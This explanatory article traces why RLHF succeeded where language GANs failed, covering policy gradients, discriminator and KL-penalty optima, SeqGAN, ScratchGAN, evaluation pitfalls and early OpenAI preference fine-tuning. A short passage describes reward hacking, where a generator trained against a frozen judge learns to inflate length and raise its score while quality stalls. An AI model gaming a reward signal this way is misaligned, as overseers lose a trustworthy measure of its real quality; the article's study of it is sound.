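# Why RLHF succeeded where language GANs failed

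## Background: training a text generator against a learned judge

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods for improving a text generator by training it against a second neural network, here called the judge. The judge scores the generator's output, and training adjusts the generator to raise its scores. In a GAN, the judge is a discriminator, which learns to tell human text from generated text. In RLHF, it is a reward model, which learns to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

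Researchers tried GANs on text before RLHF. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained a small generator this way, and similar systems followed. By 2019, existing language GANs did no better than models trained the ordinary way, to predict the next word of human text, according to the evaluations summarized in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019). RLHF, by contrast, turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible. It is now one of several stages in training a chatbot.

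On paper the two methods have a great deal in common, which is what makes the difference in outcome puzzling.

### Why both methods need policy gradients

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network reads the prompt and the text so far, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text y in answer to a prompt x is therefore a product of single steps:

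π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) · π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy. They also stress the size of the problem. The LLaMA models choose among 32,000 tokens at every step, which allows roughly 10⁹⁰ different texts of only twenty tokens.

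Maximum likelihood training (MLE) is the usual way to set the weights. It raises the probability that the network gives to each actual next token in human text. A model trained this way on a large general corpus is called a pretrained model. Training it further in the same way on example answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

MLE has a weakness, called exposure bias, that drew people to GANs. During training the network only continues human text, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included, so it can end up in contexts that never occurred in training. A judge that scores the generator's own finished output looks like a remedy. For text such as poems and chat there is no ready-made scoring formula, as Yu and colleagues noted, so the judge has to be trained too.

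It is easy to train an image generator against a learned judge, or discriminator, because pixel values are continuous numbers. Calculus gives the direction in which each pixel should shift to raise the discriminator's score, and backpropagation carries that information back into the generator's weights. This doesn't work for text because tokens are discrete. If the generator outputs token 4,071 in the vocabulary, there is no token 4,071.01 for it to shift to. Random sampling is also an obstacle, because a tiny change in the weights changes the probabilities a little, but the drawn token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. The score of a sampled text therefore has no useful gradient.

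In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Ian Goodfellow, lead author of the first GAN paper, listed three ways around the discreteness of text: the REINFORCE algorithm, continuous approximations to the random draw, and generators that output continuous word representations for later decoding. SeqGAN and many of its successors took the first approach. RLHF faces the same problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the discreteness of text as the reason RLHF typically uses reinforcement learning.

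REINFORCE is the simplest policy gradient method. Write R(y) for the judge's score of a text y. The generator should maximize the average score of its own samples, and the gradient of that average is

∇_θ E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ], with y drawn from π_θ.

The identity holds because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. In practice, the program samples some texts, scores them, computes how to change the weights to make each text more likely, and multiplies each change by that text's score. The judge only supplies the score, so the program doesn't need to differentiate through the sampled tokens.

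The training signal is noisy because a single number scores the whole text. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that training favours texts that score above average. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, also limits how far one update can move the policy. GRPO, a newer variant, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

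### The GAN loop

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed the loop for continuous data. For text, with a policy gradient in place of backpropagation, one round goes like this:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts, and the program draws a batch of human texts from the dataset.
2. The discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a text is human, takes a training step that raises log D on the human texts and log(1 − D) on the generated ones. The labels record only where each text came from, not how good it is (real-versus-fake labels).
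3. The generator writes a fresh batch, the discriminator scores it, and a policy gradient step makes the high-scoring texts more likely.
4. The program returns to the first step, with a changed generator to catch.

The discriminator is a co-trained judge, because it keeps changing along with the generator.

What score does it end up giving? Let p(y) be the probability of a text in the human data and q(y) its probability under the generator. For each text the discriminator maximizes p log D + q log(1 − D), and the maximum lies at

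D∗(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

The logit of a probability D is log(D / (1 − D)), which for the optimal discriminator equals log(p(y)/q(y)). The ideal discriminator's score therefore measures how much more common a text is in human writing than in the generator's output. It does not measure quality, so even an excellent answer gets a low score if the generator produces it more often than humans do.

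Some recent systems train the discriminator with a pairwise (Bradley-Terry) loss, which teaches it to score a reference text above a generated one instead of classifying each alone. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the optimal score is still the same log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against an optimal discriminator, the generator does best when q equals p, at which point D is ½ everywhere. They also proved that training converges to this point, but their proof assumes that each update acts directly on the probability distribution. In practice, updates act on network weights, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* acknowledges that no theory predicted whether the game would converge in that case.

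MLE also aims at q = p. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out, following earlier work, that a policy gradient with the exact ratio p/q as its reward is on average the MLE gradient. Any advantage of an adversarial judge over MLE could then come only from how it moves the generator toward that target. The researchers hoped that a learned score would generalize to texts the dataset does not cover and so give a smoother signal.

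### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues describe it, starts from a pretrained model and has three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers turns the pretrained model into one that responds sensibly to prompts.
2. That model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people mark which they prefer (a preference label). A reward model r, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that returns one number, learns to predict the choices.
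3. The reward model stops learning, and a policy gradient method trains the generator to raise its score.

The second stage assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, so the two methods can use the same formula to fit the judge, although their labels differ.

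In the third stage the generator maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the generator's own outputs. Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the one from the first stage. The coefficient β controls how strongly the generator is penalized for moving away from π_ref.

The reward model is therefore a frozen judge, but only within a round. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can collect new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, fit a new reward model and repeat the training, though most of their own comparisons used outputs from the supervised models.

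For this objective too the optimum has a closed form:

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Take the KL penalty away and the optimum is a model that always writes the single highest-scoring text. That would happen, they stress, even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

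### One example, two targets

Ma and colleagues show how far apart these two optima are with a toy case in which a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference data contain A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator produces A 20% of the time and B 80%.

The optimal discriminator's logit is log(0.8/0.2) for A and log(0.2/0.8) for B, so it scores A higher by log 16, or about 2.77. A policy gradient step therefore makes A more likely. If the generator reaches 80% A and the discriminator is again optimal, both logits are zero and the discriminator no longer pushes the generator either way. If the generator overshoots to 95% A, A's logit minus B's becomes log(0.8/0.95) − log(0.2/0.05), or about −1.56, so the discriminator now scores B higher.

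If we replace the discriminator with a frozen reward that scores A higher than B by 1, and use the same backwards generator as the reference model, the optimum multiplies the odds of A, which start at 0.25, by exp(1/β). That gives 65% A at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. The reward gap is 1 in both cases, and would still be 1 if the generator wrote only A. Only the KL penalty stops the generator, at a point that depends on β, the size of the gap and the starting model. The 80% in the data does not affect that point, so the output at β = 0.36 would match the data only by coincidence.

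Freezing the discriminator turns it into a fixed reward. The appendix of *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, contains the relevant algebra. If the reward is the log-ratio between a target distribution and the reference model, β = 1 recovers the target exactly and any smaller β overshoots it. The table applies this to the toy case.

| β | Share of A, frozen reward with gap 1 | Share of A, frozen discriminator with gap 2.77 |
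|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

A discriminator trained alongside the generator stops pushing it once the generator matches the data distribution, while a frozen reward keeps pushing until something else stops it. A GAN that works perfectly reproduces the distribution of its data, bad answers included. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate why this may be undesirable: if half of all people believe a misconception, a faithful imitator will repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. RLHF instead aims at a reweighted version of the starting model, which can in principle be better than the average human text it learned from.

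A frozen reward can also fail in a way that a perfect GAN could not, because if it favours an irrelevant feature, training will keep pushing the generator to produce more of it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen language models against a discriminator that was either frozen or updated online. The frozen discriminator had learned to score longer answers higher. When training started from an SFT model, answer lengths ended up 0.46 to 0.48 away from the human ones, in units of 2,048 tokens, or nearly a thousand tokens. By the end, the frozen discriminator ranked generated answers above human ones more than nine times out of ten. With online updates, the distance in length was only 0.07 to 0.09. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, the distance stayed below 0.05 even with a frozen discriminator.

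In reward hacking, or overoptimization, the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites this danger as a reason to return to a discriminator that learns along with the generator.

### Three ways GAN training fails

The self-cancelling push is a property of an ideal discriminator, one retrained to its optimum after every small generator step. Actual GANs had trouble getting close to that ideal, and three failures recurred.

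Discriminator dominance means that the discriminator separates real from generated text so well that every generated text scores about equally badly. This happens easily. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained an image GAN for up to 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the images looked remarkably good. A text generator early in training produces word salad, which is if anything easier to detect than those images.

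The reward signal vanishes when the sampled outputs get nearly equal rewards, so the generator has nothing to learn from. Under REINFORCE, if every text earns the same reward, the updates cancel on average, because the generator cannot make every text more likely at once. *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that in GAN training the discriminator very commonly gives almost all generated texts a tiny output, and warns that even a carefully chosen baseline does not solve this.

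A dominant discriminator is an obvious cause of a vanishing signal, but how much damage it does depends on whether the generator receives probabilities or logits. Suppose two bad texts have logits of −9 and −11. Their probabilities of being human are about 0.0001 and 0.00002, which are practically the same, but their logits differ by 2, which is plenty to learn from if the difference is meaningful. Che and colleagues rescaled the scores within each batch for a similar reason, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a comparable effect. In his tutorial, Goodfellow argues that a dominant discriminator is fine, since only an optimal one estimates the ratio p/q correctly, and that the solution is a better-shaped reward. Arjovsky and Bottou disagree, reporting that updates get worse as the discriminator improves, even with the reshaped objective that Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended.

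Mode collapse means that the generator produces only a few kinds of output and loses the variety of the data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* says that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, and explains collapse by the order in which the two networks are optimised. In theory, the discriminator adjusts fully to each change in the generator. If the generator instead adjusts fully to a fixed discriminator, its best move is to put all its probability on the output that the discriminator currently rates highest. In the toy case, it always produces A. Further training then makes the discriminator rate B higher, because B is missing from the generator's output. The generator switches to B, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned in 2014 against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Training against a frozen reward with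 no KL penalty leads to a similar collapse, but without the cycling.

### Five candidate explanations

InstructGPT differed from SeqGAN in at least five ways, each of which could plausibly explain its success. Comparing only these two systems therefore cannot show which differences mattered.

- Preference labels: people's choices between outputs carry information about quality, whereas a real-versus-fake label carries only a text's origin. On this account RLHF works because its judge learned something worth optimizing.
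- A frozen judge: RLHF turns a two-player game into ordinary optimization of a fixed target. The generator no longer has to chase a reward that moves after every update.
- A strong pretrained model: the text GANs started from random weights or from likelihood training on a modest dataset, while RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluently. Chaudhari and colleagues consider pretraining necessary for a good initial representation of so complex a space of texts.
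- The KL penalty: it keeps the generator close to a model that is already fluent and varied, and near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of this kind of training to the KL term and not to the maximization of reward.
- Scale: Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, whereas de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used small recurrent networks and an Nvidia P100 graphics processor. Perhaps adversarial training would have worked too, given bigger networks, more data and larger batches.

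## SeqGAN and the text GANs of 2016 to 2019

SeqGAN met none of the five conditions just listed in the form that InstructGPT did, so it is a useful baseline for the later cases. Its generator was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard language model of the time. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of the text so far in a fixed-size vector. The discriminator was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in windows of neighbouring tokens.

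### How SeqGAN worked

Yu and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood on the task data until it stopped improving. They called this step pretraining, but unlike GPT-3's pretraining, it used only the ten to sixteen thousand texts that the GAN would later imitate, so the generator could learn about language only from them. They then trained the discriminator to tell those texts from the generator's samples, and after that they alternated between training the two networks.

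The main technical addition was a way to spread the reward over the tokens. The discriminator can only score a finished text, so plain REINFORCE would reward all twenty tokens of a sequence equally, good and bad alike. To value the fifth token, SeqGAN keeps the first five, has the generator complete the text N times at random, and averages the discriminator's scores for these completions, or rollouts:

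Q(y₁ … y_t) = (1/N) · Σₙ D(y₁ … y_t, completion n)

The last token needs only one score, so a twenty-token sequence needs 19N + 1 scores from the discriminator. This procedure is slow. It shows more precisely which tokens raise or lower the discriminator's score, but it adds no information about human text.

SeqGAN used the discriminator's probability D as the reward rather than its logit, which made it prone to a vanishing reward signal. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues stopped maximum likelihood training after 20 epochs (passes through the data), though it took about 150 to level off. The adversarial phase then improved the generator only slowly and erratically, which they attributed to the discriminator giving uniformly low rewards to near-random text.

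SeqGAN's results also depended on how often each network was updated. With many generator updates for each discriminator update, the results improved quickly at first, but then the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator was retrained on fresh samples after every generator update. Holding the discriminator fixed for longer made the results worse, so freezing it could not, on its own, have made SeqGAN succeed.

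### The oracle test

To measure success exactly, Yu and colleagues needed data from a known distribution. They gave a second LSTM random weights, called it the oracle, and used it to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which they used in place of human text. After training, each generator produced 100,000 sequences. Its score, where lower is better, was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the oracle assigned to the generator's output.

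Random tokens scored 10.31, the maximum likelihood (MLE) model 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74. These figures only make sense as averages per token, which would mean the oracle gave SeqGAN's typical token about 35% more probability than the MLE model's. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry also judged whether each of 60 short poems was written by a person or a machine. They attributed 60% of the real poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the MLE model's.

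These look like solid gains. The trouble is in the formula for the oracle score. The full KL divergence between the generator's distribution q and the oracle's distribution p is

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[−log p(y)] − H(q),

where H(q), the entropy, measures how varied the generator's output is. The oracle score keeps the first term and drops the second, so a generator pays nothing for losing variety. Take the earlier toy case, in which the data contain answer A 80% of the time and B 20%. A perfect generator scores 0.50, and a generator that only ever writes A scores 0.22, which counts as better. Expert ratings of single poems have much the same blind spot.

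### A free improvement to the baseline

Lowering a language model's temperature trades variety for quality with much less computation, because it requires no further training. The model's last layer produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The temperature, α, is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At α = 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and close to α = 0 the model almost always picks the first word.

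*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) tried it on the oracle test and compared the results with the published scores of SeqGAN and its successors, including LeakGAN, which gives the generator access to the discriminator's internal features.

| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| MLE, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
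| MLE, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| MLE, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The winner in the last row repeats a single sequence over and over, so the test was rewarding the wrong thing.

To compare models fairly, Caccia and colleagues proposed a temperature sweep. They sampled from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. A model whose curve is better everywhere writes better text at any given level of diversity. On real news sentences, they measured quality by how probable the samples were under a language model trained on real news. They measured diversity by training a new language model on the samples and testing it on real news. The new model scores poorly if the samples are all alike.

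"Language GANs Falling Short" also tuned the GANs more heavily than the MLE model. It built its own version of SeqGAN, with the improvements from later papers as optional parts, and ran 300 trials to find the best combination, while the MLE model got a sixth as many. The MLE model still beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning, at every level of diversity, on both synthetic data and news. It also did better on measures of word overlap. At a temperature of 0.8, its news sentences shared more five-word sequences with real news than LeakGAN's did (a score of 0.32 against 0.27) and resembled one another less (0.41 against 0.51). Only cooperative training, which avoids reinforcement learning and has an objective similar to MLE's, tied with the MLE model, and only on the synthetic data.

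Caccia and colleagues also saw the generator's entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. That would explain why tests that measured only quality had favoured GANs. They left open whether the adversarial phase did anything useful besides lowering entropy.

The sweep also weakens the original reason for using GANs. Maximum likelihood won even on the longer news sentences, where it should have done worst if exposure bias were the main cause of poor samples, since mistakes can accumulate over a longer text. On the datasets of the time, exposure bias seems to have been a smaller problem than the ones GANs introduced.

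### Tuning, luck and small steps

Text GANs are sensitive to their settings and random seeds, and papers tended to report the best run. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly therefore trained each model with 100 randomly chosen settings on 600,000 short English sentences, retrained it seven times with the best setting and averaged the results. Human raters then scored 200 samples from each model for grammar and sense on a scale from 1 to 5.

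Real sentences averaged 4.27 and the ordinary language model 3.37. The simplest GAN, trained with plain REINFORCE and no rollouts, averaged 3.49, but its lead over the language model was well within the spread between runs. Its samples were also less varied, with about 35,000 distinct four-token sequences against 43,500 for the language model. The version with rollouts, which was closest to the original SeqGAN, averaged 2.78. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model, and that the language model wasn't convincingly better than the plain REINFORCE version either.

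The search also favoured very low learning rates for the generator. Semeniuta and colleagues tuned the models on the Fréchet distance, which turns sentences into vectors and compares the distribution of generated sentences with that of real ones. The best result came at the lowest learning rate they tried, which they equate with no GAN training. Caccia and colleagues likewise got their best GANs with the smallest learning rate and a long phase of likelihood training beforehand.

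A tiny learning rate is a crude substitute for the KL penalty, because it keeps the generator near its starting model. It protected these generators from damage but did not make the discriminator's reward worth optimizing, so staying close to the starting model cannot be the only reason RLHF succeeded.

### ScratchGAN

All of the successful runs so far began with maximum likelihood training. Without it, most of the GANs that Semeniuta and colleagues tested barely did better than random output. In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues built ScratchGAN, whose generator had no likelihood training, to test whether adversarial training alone could teach a network language. Its generator and discriminator both used GloVe word vectors pretrained on a large body of text, so the system did not learn entirely from scratch.

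A dense reward was one key part of ScratchGAN. Its discriminator is an LSTM that scores the text after every token, so no rollouts are necessary. The reward for a token is 2D − 1, where D is the probability that the text so far is real, and each token also gets credit for later rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. Even incoherent text contains the occasional plausible pair of words, so the generator has something to learn from at the start. In the best news model γ was 0.23, so a reward three tokens later counted for only about 1%. That generator was optimizing little more than the next word or two, although other discount factors worked nearly as well.

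The other ingredient was large batches, which cancel out some of the noise in the policy gradient by averaging over more samples. ScratchGAN used batches of 512 sequences for news and 768 for Wikipedia text, while *SeqGAN tensorflow*, a public reimplementation based on the original code, uses 64. Going from 64 to 512 cuts the sampling noise by a factor of nearly three. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, batch size helped the most. Regularizing the discriminator so that it could not just memorize the training sentences also helped a lot.

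The Fréchet distance on news fell to 0.015, from 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like model without likelihood training. Lower is better, and the scale differs from the one Semeniuta and colleagues used. None of the 50 training runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed. Known techniques could therefore fix much of the notorious instability of text GANs.

ScratchGAN did slightly better than a maximum likelihood (MLE) model on Fréchet distance but far worse on perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of real text, expressed as a number of equally likely options. ScratchGAN's perplexity on news was 154 and the MLE model's was 42, so the MLE model gave the actual next word, on average, almost four times as much probability.

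Both comparisons are biased. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues picked their GAN by Fréchet distance and the MLE model by perplexity, so each model won on the measure used to select it. They also point out that perplexity favours a model trained to minimize it, whereas a GAN can leave out some of the data's variety. But the Fréchet distance is rather insensitive to word order, and ScratchGAN was weak on grammar. One of its news samples begins "We do not go the Blues because that I spent in ten months". The MLE model also wrote badly, as in "It came out the five days of the developing player waiting to begin".

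Adversarial training now worked roughly as well as maximum likelihood for a small network, though it produced somewhat worse grammar and required much more computation. The news generator was trained on a dataset of 300,000 sentences. At 512 sentences a step for at least 100,000 steps, it generated more than 51 million sentences during training.

### The argument that GANs are overkill for text

*Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) offers a theoretical reason for these results. The paper argues that for common kinds of language model, making generated text hard to distinguish from real text amounts to maximizing likelihood, so maximizing likelihood directly is simpler.

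The first illustration is a model that gives each word a fixed probability, regardless of context. Maximum likelihood fits it by counting words. A GAN would generate some text, detect that "the" is rarer there than in real text, raise its probability, and repeat. If this process ever converges, no word is too rare or too common, so the probabilities are exactly the ones that counting would have given.

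The general version starts with a distinguisher f, which gives every text a number between 0 and 1, higher if the text looks generated. Its advantage is

a = E_q[f] − E_p[f],

the average for generated text minus the average for real text. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect distinguisher has 1. Now take a log-linear model, in which the probability of a text is proportional to exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …) for some fixed features f₁, f₂ and so on. A softmax output layer has this form if one treats the layers below it as fixed. The gradient of the KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimizes is then

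∂KL(p ‖ q_θ)/∂θᵢ = E_q[fᵢ] − E_p[fᵢ].

The right-hand side is feature i's advantage as a distinguisher. Maximum likelihood training stops when all these gradients are zero, which happens exactly when no feature distinguishes the model's text from real text. The divergence is convex in θ, so neither method can get stuck in a false minimum, and a GAN that converged would reach the maximum likelihood solution.

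What if the distinguisher is not one of the model's features? Then one can build it in. If f has advantage a on the training texts, define a new model that makes suspicious texts less likely:

q′(y) = q(y) · exp(−a · f(y)) / Z.

This is the RLHF optimum from the background section, with −f as the reward and 1/a as β. The new model's log-loss (its average −log probability for the training texts) is lower by at least a²/2. The log-loss changes by a · E_S[f] + log Z, and log Z is at most −a · E_q[f] + a²/2, where E_S is the average over the training texts and E_q is the average over the old model's texts. Since E_q[f] − E_S[f] is the advantage a, the total change is at most −a² + a²/2 = −a²/2. A discriminator that is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5, so building it into the model lowers the log-loss by at least 0.125. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also prove a converse, that any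 model with a lower log-loss yields a discriminator that can tell the old model's texts from the training texts better than chance.

The obstacle is Z, which sums over all possible texts. The main theorem avoids this sum by using a distinguisher that works on single tokens. The distinguisher is given the beginning of a real text, followed by either the real next token or a generated one, so Z sums only over the vocabulary. Each round of finding a distinguisher and building it into the model lowers the log-loss by at least a guaranteed amount. Log-loss can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of rounds the search procedure no longer finds a distinguisher with an advantage above a chosen threshold ε. The running time grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

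Maximizing likelihood also makes a generator's output hard to distinguish from real data only if the generator's family of models is about as expressive as the family of distinguishers. Otherwise the generator cannot correct the differences they detect, and the model with the highest likelihood may not be the most convincing one. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling human ages as equally likely from 0 up to some maximum m. Maximum likelihood must set m to 119, the age of the oldest living person, because any lower value gives that person zero probability. But this model makes about 17% of people older than 100, so its output is easy to tell from real data. A smaller m would produce more convincing ages, even though its likelihood would be lower.

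SeqGAN trained a small LSTM against a convolutional discriminator, a setup arguably closer to the age example than to the theorem. The next-token version also leaves out exposure bias, the problem GANs were meant to fix, because its distinguisher sees only real text before the token it judges.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the token-level result on SeqGAN by training it with its default settings and then building the discriminator into the generator's next-word predictions. The likelihood improved by at least as much as their formula predicts. This confirms the mathematics and means that the discriminator still contained usable information that the generator had not learned through the policy gradient.

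If text GANs and maximum likelihood share a target, that would explain why text GANs never clearly overtook maximum likelihood. But a shared target would also predict a tie, and ScratchGAN's perplexity was nearly four times that of maximum likelihood. Something must therefore have gone wrong in training.

The claim has also softened. The first version, *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022), calls the adversarial approach "effectively a roundabout method of maximizing likelihood". The published version says it "can be seen as an indirect method", turns the title into a question, and adds that likelihood does not always track the quality people perceive. If the argument is right, preference labels seem important. A reward model trained on people's choices gives the generator a target other than the distribution of its training text, so maximum likelihood on that text is not a more direct way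 to reach it.

### The argument from small scale

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Planning in LLMs Insights from AlphaGo* doesn't accept the equivalence, arguing that anything can be made equivalent to anything if described abstractly enough, and that image GANs always behaved quite differently from likelihood-based image models. The commenter suspects that text GANs failed because reinforcement learning is inefficient and the models were tiny, and adds that ordinary language models would not look impressive either with so little data and computing power.

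An argument from Alvarez-Melis and colleagues weakens the comparison with images. A language model can compute the probability of a text quickly, one token at a time, while the same calculation for large images is slow or intractable. GANs avoid this calculation, which is a real advantage with images but hardly helps with text.

The commenter is clearly right about size, though. *SeqGAN tensorflow* has a vocabulary of 5,000 and uses 32 numbers each for its word vectors and LSTM state, which comes to about 333,000 weights. Nearly all of them are in the tables that convert words to vectors and back, and only about 8,000 are in the LSTM itself. The layer sizes listed for ScratchGAN's news model imply five or six million trainable weights. The smallest InstructGPT model has 1.3 billion, about 4,000 times as many as SeqGAN, and the largest has about 500,000 times as many. The gap in data is even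 wider. SeqGAN's poems contained about 328,000 characters, whereas GPT-3 was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens.

Small size alone can't explain why GANs lost to maximum likelihood, because the competing MLE models were small too. On Wikipedia text, the MLE model's LSTM was much larger than ScratchGAN's. Size could explain the loss only if adversarial training gains more from scale than maximum likelihood does. This is plausible, because maximum likelihood gets a correct answer for every token of every training text, so it learns something even from a small batch. A policy gradient has to discover good tokens by sampling them, and its estimates are noisy unless the batch is large. Consistent with this, ScratchGAN's biggest single improvement came from larger batches. But that result doesn't show whether a larger model would also help, and nobody in this period trained a text GAN anywhere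 near the size of GPT-3. Rerunning SeqGAN's method with a pretrained generator is a more direct test, and two groups tried that in 2020.

The commenter also guesses that, because learning directly from text is so efficient, GANs belong in a later phase of training, to refine an already trained language model. RLHF is used at this stage. SeqGAN was too, in a sense, but the model it had to refine had been trained on only about 16,000 poems or 11,000 speech paragraphs.

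### What the text GANs lacked

The table sets SeqGAN and ScratchGAN against the five candidate explanations.

| Condition | SeqGAN | ScratchGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | No, real-versus-fake labels | No, real-versus-fake labels |
| Frozen judge | No, co-trained | No, co-trained |
| Strong pretrained model | No, likelihood training on the task data only | No, random weights plus ready-made word vectors |
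| KL penalty | No | No |
| Scale | About 0.33 million weights | About 5 to 6 million weights |

These systems lacked all five conditions, so their failure fits every explanation on the list. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where only some of the conditions hold.

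## Fine-tuning GPT-2 and GPT-3 from human preferences, 2019 to 2022

Three OpenAI studies established RLHF for language models between 2019 and 2022. It is hard to use them to choose among the five explanations, because nearly all the conditions were in place from the first study on. But each study included a few side comparisons that provide some evidence. The studies also used a new standard of success, which explains part of the contrast with text GANs.

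### Happy endings from 5,000 choices

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters, about 2,300 times as many as SeqGAN, on two kinds of task. In the style tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens, and the continuation was supposed to be either happy or vividly descriptive. In the summarization tasks, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit. Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary that serves as a human-written reference.

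Contractors saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer, and it predicted the choice with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

P(person picks output b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

In an earlier version of the project, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the generator changed.

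PPO then trained the generator on two million of its own outputs. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a control loop that raised the KL coefficient β when the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. The target was 6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for descriptive text and 10 for happy text. At 10 nats, the tuned model gives its own typical continuation about 22,000 times the probability that the starting model does, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

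Labelers preferred text from the model tuned on 5,000 choices to text from the untuned model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

In a side experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a generator against a classifier of positive Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the generator trained on human choices 77% of the time. Both generators were pretrained and used a KL penalty, so the source of the reward model's labels made a large difference even with those in place. The review classifier at least rewarded positive language, while nothing in the training of a discriminator that separates book excerpts from generated ones would have led it to favour happy text.

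### Labels gathered once or during training

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels in two ways. In the offline version, contractors compared outputs of the original model before reinforcement learning began, and the reward model then stayed frozen. In the online version, contractors kept comparing the generator's latest outputs while it trained. They retrained the reward model 19 times during this process, each time starting from GPT-2 and using all the labels collected so far. This was meant to keep the reward model reliable, because one that has seen only GPT-2's outputs must score less and less familiar text as the generator changes.

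The two versions tied on the style tasks. For summaries, labelers preferred the online version 64% of the time on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% of the time on news. Some of this gap may be luck, since results varied between runs. On Reddit posts, a model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000.

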